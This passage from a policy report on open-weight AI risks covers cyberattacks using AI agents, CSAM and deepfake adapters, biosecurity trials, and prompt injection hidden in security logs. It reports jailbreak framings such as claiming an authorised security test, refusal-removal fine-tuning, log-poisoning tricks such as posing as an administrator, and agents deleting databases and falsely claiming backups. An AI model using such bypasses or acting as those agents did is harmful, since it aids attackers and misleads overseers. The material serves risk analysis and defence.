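By 6 October, more than five weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert for this, a researcher who writes about open models and thought it weakened the case for banning them. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weak evidence that criminals were ignoring the model, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used. Even Hugging Face, which had a detailed log, couldn't tell at first what kind of model had attacked it. Five weeks is also little time for an attack to be planned, carried out, investigated and written up.

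There is more public evidence of defensive use, but most of it comes from Z.AI. The company says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache products. Experts reviewed the findings, according to news.baeke.info, and the oldest flaw dated from 1981. Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high, while SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 as medium to high, a lower threshold. Z.AI and its partners found these flaws before the announcement, so the count shows what the model can do for a developer working with professional security teams, not what outside users have achieved with the downloaded weights or with OpenVuln.

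Z.AI's model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, but that figure can't settle the matter either, because it doesn't distinguish attackers' downloads from defenders'.

### Was two weeks a head start?

The closest thing to a measurement is Z.AI's public ledger of flaws found by its models. Around the launch, it listed 53 as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo, meaning that their details were still secret. So about 98 per cent were not yet public when the two weeks began. The ledger can't show how many had been fixed by 28 August, because an embargoed flaw may already have a fix and a disclosed one may not. Z.AI could fill that gap by publishing the date of each fix.

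The usual timetable for repairs makes a large effect unlikely. If maintainers received a report on 14 August and had the customary 90 days, their deadline was 12 November. The weights came out 14 days after the report, so for the remaining 76 days anyone could run the same model on the same projects and perhaps find the same flaws. Anthropic's experience with Project Glasswing, where maintainers asked for reports to come more slowly, suggests that many maintainers would have needed most of that time.

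Many defenders outside China had a longer head start through Glasswing, whose first members had been using Mythos Preview since April, more than four months before a comparable open-weight model appeared. Chinese companies could not buy Anthropic's models, so Z.AI's early access may have been their first chance to work with anything similar. Foreign users would benefit from that access only to the extent that Z.AI's partners reported flaws in the software those users run.

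Staged release can still be useful for open weights, but it works differently from the vetting at OpenAI and Anthropic. A closed developer can limit its strongest hacking functions to vetted customers for as long as it likes, and withdraw them from anyone who misuses them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone can get them, and the developer can't restrict access again if it later discovers a problem. The length of the restricted stage therefore matters a great deal, and two weeks is better suited to final tests than to repairs. Moonshot later left about a month between offering Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights.

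Tests during that stage matter only if a bad result can stop publication. Z.AI announced its two-week timetable at the start and kept to it. CAISI and AISI had tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the model became available to download.

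## Attacks in which open models were used

Few published investigations tie an open-weight model to a real attack. Investigators identified the model in two of the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, and it contributed little to either attack. AI agents did serious damage in two other cases, but accounts of those attacks don't establish which model the agents ran on.

| Case | Model | What the AI did | Damage |
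|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug malware in Ukraine, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder, on a hosted service | Wrote commands for collecting files | No figures in Ukraine's notice |
| Hacker in Zhuhai, China, May 2026 | DeepSeek, on its developer's service | Chose targets and tried published exploits | None from the AI's attempts; the hacker stole data from three organisations by hand |
| Taiwan's government, July 2026 | Not established | Ran most of a four-day break-in | 85 accounts and over 2,500 personnel records |
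| JadePuffer ransomware, reported July 2026 | Not established | Ran the break-in and the extortion | 1,342 configuration items lost, whole databases deleted |
| Russian-language forums, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nothing beyond what users discussed | None recorded |

### Malware that asked Qwen for commands

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found a malicious program called LameHug in emails to government bodies from a sender posing as a ministry official. LameHug collected information about the infected computer and copied documents from it. It got its commands by sending written descriptions of them to a language model, according to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the agency that oversees CERT-UA. CERT-UA linked the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special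 services control.

The Hacker News (2025) quotes CERT-UA identifying the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The identification is reliable because the malware had to specify which model it was calling. But the hackers had already written descriptions of the commands they wanted into the program, so they could have asked the model once, saved its answers in the malware and not called it again. Commands worded differently each time might help malware evade security software that looks for known commands. Anyone with ordinary scripting skills could have written the commands without the model.

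LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service rather than running a private copy, so Hugging Face could have cut off the accounts involved, and a victim's network staff could have noticed the traffic.

### A hacker whose own agent gave the operation away

A year later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai, in southern China. The hacker ran a DeepSeek model inside Hermes Agent, free software that turns a model into an agent.

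The identification is again firm, because Unit 42 recovered the session logs. As far as Unit 42 could reconstruct, the hacker set a task through the messaging app Telegram and the agent did the rest of that session alone. It looked for products with serious known flaws, downloaded exploit code that other people had published and tried it. When the first product was a dead end, the agent chose a more widely used one. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 exposed systems in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but it couldn't break into them because the pages it needed required a login.

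Unit 42 thinks the attack narrowly failed, because less carefully configured targets would have been compromised. That may be right, but ordinary scanning software also checks many machines for known flaws. The agent mainly added the ability to change plans without being told to, and to do in minutes the target analysis that Unit 42 estimates would take hundreds of hours by hand.

The hacker did more harm by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. A closed model may have helped with these attacks. Unit 42 found that the hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to folders used for developing exploits, and it calls the overlap with the successful attacks "notable". Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, so it couldn't confirm the link. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it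 had already disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign.

The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service, which would still exist if the company stopped publishing weights. The campaign therefore did not depend on the published weights.

### The break-in at Taiwan's government

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream described an AI-run break-in at an unnamed Asian government. The *Financial Times* reported that the target was Taiwan. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack a day after Dream's post, in a statement that did not mention China.

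SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. Over about four days in early July, up to eight agents at a time mapped 21 connected government systems and guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts. All but one of those accounts gave access to internal systems with no further check. The agents copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also targeted a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but the passage from Dream's post in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes scanning them for weaknesses, not breaking in.

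The attack is therefore well established, though the detailed figures come from Dream, which found an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files. It is less clear whether the attackers used an open model. CyberScoop writes that they used "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the products it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent frameworks. it-daily's *Autonomous AI agent frameworks evolve rapidly* describes them as layers around models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can download the framework, but the model it uses may be closed. Axios reported more precisely that the hackers had used open-source AI *agents*.

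The underlying models at first refused to carry out some of the attack, and the operators got past this by describing the work as an authorised security test. This suggests that the models' refusals had not been removed beforehand. A hosted closed model might well have behaved this way, but so might an unmodified open one, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests.

Only the Zhuhai hacker has a documented link to DeepSeek, but *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, lists it with Hermes and OpenClaw as free tools shared by the Zhuhai hacker, JadePuffer and the Taiwan attack. It attributes their similar abilities to these shared tools. Tenable is more cautious about who attacked Taiwan, noting that only Dream has published an analysis of the archive and that no other firm has confirmed a link to a Chinese state body. It also prefers "near-autonomous"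 to "autonomous" because people chose the targets and assembled the system.

### Which model ran JadePuffer?

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker it named JadePuffer. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from start to finish. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate company database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. It then deleted whole databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had first copied the data elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this.

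Clark inferred from the agent's behaviour that it used a language model, but he did not identify which one. The attack code was full of comments explaining each choice, and after one failed login the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working correction 31 seconds later. Those signs are good evidence of a language model, but many models write and correct code like this. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions or settings.

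The attacker also searched for customers' access keys to the services of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. Clark raises the possibility that the agent itself ran on stolen keys, which would make the attack almost free. If so, JadePuffer could have been a case of closed-model misuse billed to a customer whose key was stolen. Citing it as evidence about open-weight models is therefore guesswork.

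Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) disputes how automatic the attack was. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm, argues that a person was still directing the model and seemed unskilled, since a competent extortionist would have kept the key. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, reports that an attacker using the same contact address returned in July with purpose-built ransomware that handled its keys properly. It searched for about 180 file types, including the formats companies use to store AI models.

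### Talk of GLM-5.2 on criminal forums

In June, about a week after Z.AI released GLM-5.2, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals. Some had persuaded the model to explain its limits. Others only had to claim that they wanted to protect their company.

The users named the model in their posts, which show interest in it but aren't linked to any attack. The posts fit CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 helps readily when a request doesn't mention a crime. Roye Bass of Halcyon, which specialises in ransomware, expected criminals to use the model in place of the malicious chatbots and stolen access keys they buy from one another. For those buyers, it would be a cheaper substitute for something they already had. Baker added that much of the AI-written malware researchers had found in real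 attacks wasn't "that good right now".

### Threat reports from the autumn

Google's report for the third quarter of 2026 is about attackers who exploit AI defences. According to CTech's *Cybercriminals are turning AI’s safety guardrails against it*, a criminal group pasted descriptions of biological and nuclear weapons into the comments of its malicious code so that AI security scanners would refuse to read it. Hugging Face met the same problem in July, but here the attackers caused the refusals on purpose. The case doesn't show which models criminals run, but it gives defenders another reason to want a model that will read hostile material.

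In late November, the security research site malspark reported five booby-trapped "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, which users had downloaded 2,428 times (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). Two of the files hid a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. The other three directed coding agents to download and run a malicious script. The attackers used the models as bait, which put people running open-weight models at risk. Some of these people were perhaps would-be hackers, since three of the models had "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names, but a defender who wants a model without refusals could also download the same files.

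### What a host can do about misuse

The best-known misuse of a closed model came to light because the developer was monitoring how the model was used. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. CyberScoop notes that researchers thought the campaign still needed a lot of human work.

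Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It could do this because every request had passed through its own machines, which also let it see who the targets were. Google has also acted on its records. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that the company disabled assets linked to two groups that had used its Gemini model to research their targets.

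Nobody could have done the same if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no host would have logged their requests. Victims can still notice intrusions on their own networks. Taiwan's ministry did so in July, but it issued its first warnings on 20 July, more than two weeks after the attack Dream described had ended. An alert from a host might have come sooner, and it would have reached every target at once, whereas a victim sees only its own part of a campaign.

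Monitoring by a host has clear limits too. Anthropic stopped the campaign only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Closed models look worse still in the logs that Cisco's security research group Talos gathered from attackers' own computers. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes attackers using hosted tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write malicious software, run criminal campaigns and search for flaws. Most got past the refusals without any clever technique, often by claiming to have permission. One model eventually objected to helping with attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after it had built the tools.

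Biasini also reports that one attacker abandoned a model that refused a task and switched to an uncensored one, which did it without question. Uncensored models are usually modified open-weight ones, so this is probably a small, direct example of open weights letting an attacker get around a refusal. It also shows how little a ban or a refusal achieves when an attacker can easily switch models. But few of the attackers in these logs needed to switch, because so many got what they wanted from hosted models.

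### Why counting cases doesn't settle which kind is misused more

Known cases of misuse involve hosted models more often than privately run ones, and this would probably be true even if attackers preferred private models. A host has logs that link an attack to a model. With a downloaded model, investigators depend on what the attacker leaves behind. Unit 42 learned of the Zhuhai hacker because the agent, asked to share files, exposed the hacker's whole working folder to the internet. Dream found its archive online. An AI agent also helped in a series of break-ins at six Mexican government bodies, which investigators know about partly from leaked conversations that Trend Micro analysed. Sysdig watched JadePuffer on a server where someone had planted text for the attacker to read, which suggests that the server was a decoy.

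An example with invented numbers shows how badly the record could mislead:

| Where attackers run the model | Attacks a year | Share that investigators trace to a model | Cases on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a hosted service | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Privately, if this is common | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Privately, if this is rare | 40 | 20% | 8 |

A count of sixty cases against eight could mean that private misuse is twice as common as hosted misuse, or a fifth as common. Telling which is right requires a rough idea of the share of cases that investigators miss.

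The record also depends on what companies choose to investigate and publish. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's work for hacked companies, its own research and Gemini. Google can look up how hackers use Gemini, but it can't do the same for a model on a criminal's own server. Careless attackers are also easier to catch, so the known cases involving privately run models probably took less skill than the undiscovered ones.

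Journalists may also wrongly attribute an attack to open models because the agent framework was open source, as happened in the Taiwan case. The two firmly identified cases, LameHug and the Zhuhai hacker, count as misuse of open-weight models, but both attackers used a hosted service rather than downloading the weights. Either attackers seldom run such models themselves, or investigators rarely find out when they do.

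Investigators could make the record more useful by reporting separately which model an attacker used, how the investigators identified it, and whether the attacker accessed it through a hosting service. Unit 42 did this in detail.

### What the cases show about marginal risk

None of these cases clearly demonstrates marginal risk. A short script could have done the model's part in LameHug. The Taiwan case and the JadePuffer attack caused real harm, but that harm isn't evidence for or against open weights until someone identifies the models. Tenable concluded that the techniques in these attacks were familiar and that AI mainly made them faster. JadePuffer relied on flaws and default settings that had been publicly known for years.

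The Zhuhai case comes closest to showing that a permissive model can add to risk. Unit 42 thinks the hacker probably settled on DeepSeek because the American companies' controls got in the way. But the hacker used a hosted model, and the attacks made with it failed.

These cases also predate the release of the weights of Z.AI's much stronger GLM-5.3, so they can't show whether Fasano and colleagues were right to worry about that model. Lambert took the quiet first month after its release as evidence that such worries were exaggerated. He argued that if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. He contrasted this with predictions such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's that the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminal hands.

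By 30 October, after that month's run of serious software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The detection problem only partly weakens his case, because investigators could hardly miss hospitals, banks and power companies failing in large numbers, even if they missed which model was behind the attacks. The absence of such failures is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary break-ins, because victims would report those one at a time and most would never learn that an AI model was involved.

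## Open models, sexual abuse imagery and biological weapons

Investigators have seldom caught hackers running open-weight models on their own machines, but they have much firmer evidence that people who make sexual images of children do so. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it, and its analysts read the forums where offenders discuss their methods. The foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for these offenders.

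Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted image generators, because a host could log their requests and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use a hosted service. These offenders put anonymity first, so their habits may not be typical of everyone who makes sexual abuse imagery, but their stated reason is what critics of open weights would predict.

### What analysts and researchers have counted

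The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of the 2025 videos, 65 per cent fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos that analysts saw.

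If the videos are part of the total, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders probably did not make a third fewer. The foundation cautions on its web page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where analysts search and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The timing suggests that these releases gave offenders a capability they had lacked, although closed video generators also improved that year.

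Abuse of adults' images leaves more public traces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford study, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website where people share image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The researchers also hand-labelled popular versions of two open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. More than 2,000 were made to depict a particular real person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. Not all the targets were famous; one person in the "Celebrity" set had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

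Hawkins and his co-authors generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they measured the supply of tools rather than the number of abusive pictures. Only about 15 per cent of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had explicit tags. Creators have a reason to avoid such tags, since Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people. But its rule covers only the pictures shown on the site, so a model with innocent sample images could stay up whatever people made with it on their own computers.

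Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44 per cent of the small add-on models for Flux on Civitai were designed to imitate real people. This fits what Kapoor and colleagues judged earlier that year, that open image models add considerably to the risk of this kind of abuse.

Websites that host models can still limit access to harmful ones. One user had uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, so banning a few people would have removed many of them. Civitai also prohibits photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models built for that purpose on the site. Offenders trade those elsewhere. In December 2025, the foundation's analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims.

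### Why adapted models outlast the original

Most of the models on Civitai are adapters made with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. An adapter changes what an image model produces without replacing the model. Each layer of the original model contains a large grid of numbers, W. Training leaves W alone and produces two much thinner grids, A and B, which the software multiplies together and adds to the original:

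adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are each 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many, so the resulting file is small and easy to share. Hawkins and colleagues found creators who said they had used as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial that gave a training time of 15 minutes on a good home computer.

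An adapter works only with a copy of the original model, but users already have that copy, so their adapters keep working even if the developer withdraws the original. If the developer publishes a safer version, old adapters generally don't work with it, which gives people who have collected them a reason to keep using the old model. Users were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, more than 3 million times a month when the Oxford researchers wrote, although newer versions existed.

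Removing an adapter from a website has a similarly limited effect, because people can share the file privately and use it offline. The foundation's analysts have seen free adapters that offenders trained on pictures an abuser took of a girl between the ages of three and eight, who is now in her twenties. Restricting future image models would not take these tools away. It could only deny offenders the next improvement, though the video figures suggest that an improvement can matter a great deal.

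### The EU ban on nudification

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The European Union agreed to ban them after an outcry over images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Grok is a hosted service, so restricting open weights would not have prevented those images.

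The ban belongs to the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. The ban itself began to apply on 2 December. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes three parts, as negotiators agreed them in May:

- Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
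- Nobody may put an AI system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from creating such images.
- "Deployers" may not use AI systems to create them. The AI Act uses this word for people and organisations that use AI other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

The ban targets applications and uses because the same image model can produce an advertisement or a fake nude of a classmate. An application can be abusive because of its purpose or its lack of safeguards. It also has an operator who advertises it and takes payment, so regulators have someone to fine. The AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, and weights published on their own are not a system, so the ban doesn't directly forbid publishing a general-purpose image model.

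It could still affect some open releases, because the AI Act's exemption for much open-source software does not cover its list of banned practices. A developer who publishes a ready-to-use image generator with no safeguards might break the second rule. What counts as a "reasonable" measure is less clear for software whose users can delete the safeguards.

The ban mainly misses people who run a downloaded model at home for private purposes. Criminal law has to cover them, and some lawmakers want to outlaw the adapter itself. In March 2026 the UK Parliament was close to passing a bill that would make it a crime to make, possess or supply a model designed to generate child sexual abuse images. EU negotiators were considering a similar offence, while the United States had no federal law expressly against such models. Such an offence leaves the general model legal and criminalises the specialised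 file, which has no legitimate use.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests, not attacks. The most common fear is that a language model could help an untrained person do the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. The largest public experiment on this question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

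The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. From late June to late August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced the results.

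The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure, which Hong's team chose in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) did so, which means the models gave no detectable advantage on this measure.

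However, the trial had only nine successes, so it could have missed a large effect. The result is statistically consistent with language models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would be without them, or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but the tasks proved much harder. They later calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

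The smaller measures suggest that the models helped a little. People with models succeeded at growing cells more often (69 per cent, compared with 55 per cent of the others) and finished about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

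The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and the participants lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can show physical technique. In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks.

The models used in the trial are now old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in August. All of them were closed, so the trial didn't test open weights directly. But the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. On that estimate, open models matched the trial's models by early 2026.

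Closed models have also improved. In April 2026 the non-profit SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 on practical virology, and it scored higher than every human expert who had taken the test. The trial is a reason for caution about such scores, because the earlier models had also done well on written tests. Only another trial could show whether newer models give novices more help in the lab.

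The trial also doesn't cover people who already have training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test and improve far more designs than before, and that agents could help users remove the safeguards from open biology models, such as those that design proteins. If that is right, the novices in the trial belong to the group that models help least.

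### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

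The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on biology problems and on searching the web for answers. Much of the improvement on biology tests came from removing the refusals and adding web search.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but mostly by small margins. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

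OpenAI's internal threshold for "High" risk in biology is that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its safety advisers concluded that even the modified version fell short of this. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, because it gave the rival open models no harmful training.

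Because of the same weakness, the rivals may have been more dangerous than they looked. Wallace and colleagues also share the concern that small additions from successive releases can accumulate. OpenAI already treated its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones by four to eight months in biology too, the first open model at that level would have appeared between November 2025 and March 2026. The study's reassuring result therefore applies to gpt-oss and the models of its time, and is little evidence about the much stronger open models of late 2026.

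### How newer open models answer dangerous questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the broadest 2026 evaluation, measures models' willingness to help, not their ability. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer, then tested 52 models on them. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, refused 47 per cent, and GLM-5.2 refused 33 per cent.

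A newer American model, Reflection AI's open-weight Beam, did better. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, reports a score of 65 per cent on the same dangerous questions. Across all kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 89 per cent of harmful requests but complied with only 82 per cent of harmless ones. These scores are for the model as released, before anyone has retrained it.

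While SecureBio's researchers were finishing *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Google added a filter to its closed model Gemini 3.1 Pro that raised its refusals by almost 30 per cent without blocking more of the harmless questions. The paper argues that even the best closed safeguards offer "little practical security" while capable, permissive open models are free. That follows if attackers are held back by a lack of information, but the novice trial suggests that a lack of practical skill is at least as large an obstacle for beginners. The argument is stronger for trained people who lack a few specialised facts.

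### What defenders gain from the same models

In software security, a model that finds a flaw can also help the software's owner fix it, and the fix may reach users within days. A person shown in a fake nude gains nothing comparable from access to the image generator. Platforms and charities need tools that recognise and remove abusive pictures. Researchers can use open image models to make examples for training such tools, but the models already in circulation serve that purpose.

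Language models help biologists, for example in vaccine research. But a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software update, so defenders can't respond to a new threat as fast as a model works. Biologists also have less need for open weights to avoid refusals, since nearly every model in the BioTIER study answered nearly all the harmless questions.

Scientists who study dangerous pathogens are an exception, and they face much the same problem as Hugging Face did. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's questions about laboratory work with certain high-risk human viruses, and GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent. Vetted access probably suits these scientists better than it suited Hugging Face, though, because most work for institutions that a developer can check in advance, and they seldom need an answer the same night. Marshall and colleagues recommend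 vetted access for research that has both beneficial and harmful uses.

Defenders would therefore lose less from restrictions in these two fields than in software security. The case for restricting image models is that they already cause widespread harm. In biology, the case is that open models could contribute to very large numbers of deaths, though nobody has shown that they cause such harm.

A government can restrict image generators without affecting the language models that security teams use, because they are mostly separate products. Biological risks are harder to isolate because a general language model holds its knowledge of biological viruses and of software in the same weights. Blocking its release over biology would also keep it from a company investigating a break-in. A developer might be able to separate the two, but only by removing dangerous biology from the data before training.

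## Running a Chinese model inside a company's defences

When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it gave a Chinese model an intruder's live code and a log full of stolen passwords. A defender who does this has to consider four risks, which call for different precautions:

- A Chinese company's hosted service receives whatever its customers submit.
- An attacker can hijack a model by hiding instructions in the material it analyses.
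- A model may have harmful behaviour built into its weights, deliberately or not, that appears only in certain circumstances.
- The developer may stop publishing, which leaves users with an ageing model.

Running the weights locally keeps a company's data away from the model's developer. It doesn't stop the model from being hijacked or remove its built-in behaviour, and it reduces but doesn't eliminate the disruption of losing a supplier.

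### Where the data goes

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to help with state intelligence work. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political room to refuse a request for such help. A defender who sends a log to a Chinese developer's service should therefore assume that the Chinese state could obtain the log and any working credentials in it.

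A model's weights can't connect to the internet by themselves, but the software that runs them can, and so can an agent with a browser or a command line. To keep evidence in house, a company also has to block outgoing connections from the machine that runs the model.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and warned that Z.AI's service might give different results, especially on security. CAISI's findings therefore apply better to companies that download the weights than to those that use Z.AI's service.

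### Why a log can contain instructions

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts malicious instructions into an email, web page or file, and an agent reads and follows them. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is analysing as one stream of text, and can confuse the two.

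Security logs are unusually exposed to manipulation because attackers write much of their contents. A web server records the address a visitor requests, the browser name sent with the request and any username the visitor tries. An attacker who probes a website for flaws can add a message to the same request, posing as the security team and calling the event harmless.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether instructions hidden in simulated logs could make gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label attacks as benign. Each test had 120 malicious entries containing such instructions. Bluntly telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never worked, but posing as a security administrator worked 68 per cent of the time when the model had no defences.

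Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the researchers added a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict of "benign", 96 per cent of the summaries were misleading. Most of the misleading summaries left out the attack or played it down without calling it benign, so software that looks for that word would miss them. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted reduced the figure to 75 per cent, and deleting suspicious phrases as well lowered it to 27 per cent.

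Newer models would probably do better than gpt-4o-mini, but an investigator still has to worry about rare omissions. Hidden text might cause a model to leave a stolen key off its list, which is one more reason to replace credentials as broadly as Hugging Face did.

The consequences are worse if the model can also run commands. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) hid 32 malicious instructions, many worded like a company's own repair procedures, in realistic cloud records. Eight models then investigated the records with tools that appeared to run commands but only logged them.

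| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | When told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta, open-weight) | 86% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, closed) | 54% | 2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, closed) | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next (Alibaba, open-weight) | 33% | 1% |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral, open-weight) | 16% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, open-weight) | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, closed) | 9% | 1% |
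| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic, closed) | 0% | 0% |

The two Chinese models did better than three of the five American ones, and an American open-weight model did worst. Separate filters helped little, with Microsoft's flagging one of the 32 instructions and Google's flagging none, although both detected the same text when it was outside a log.

### Are Chinese models easier to hijack?

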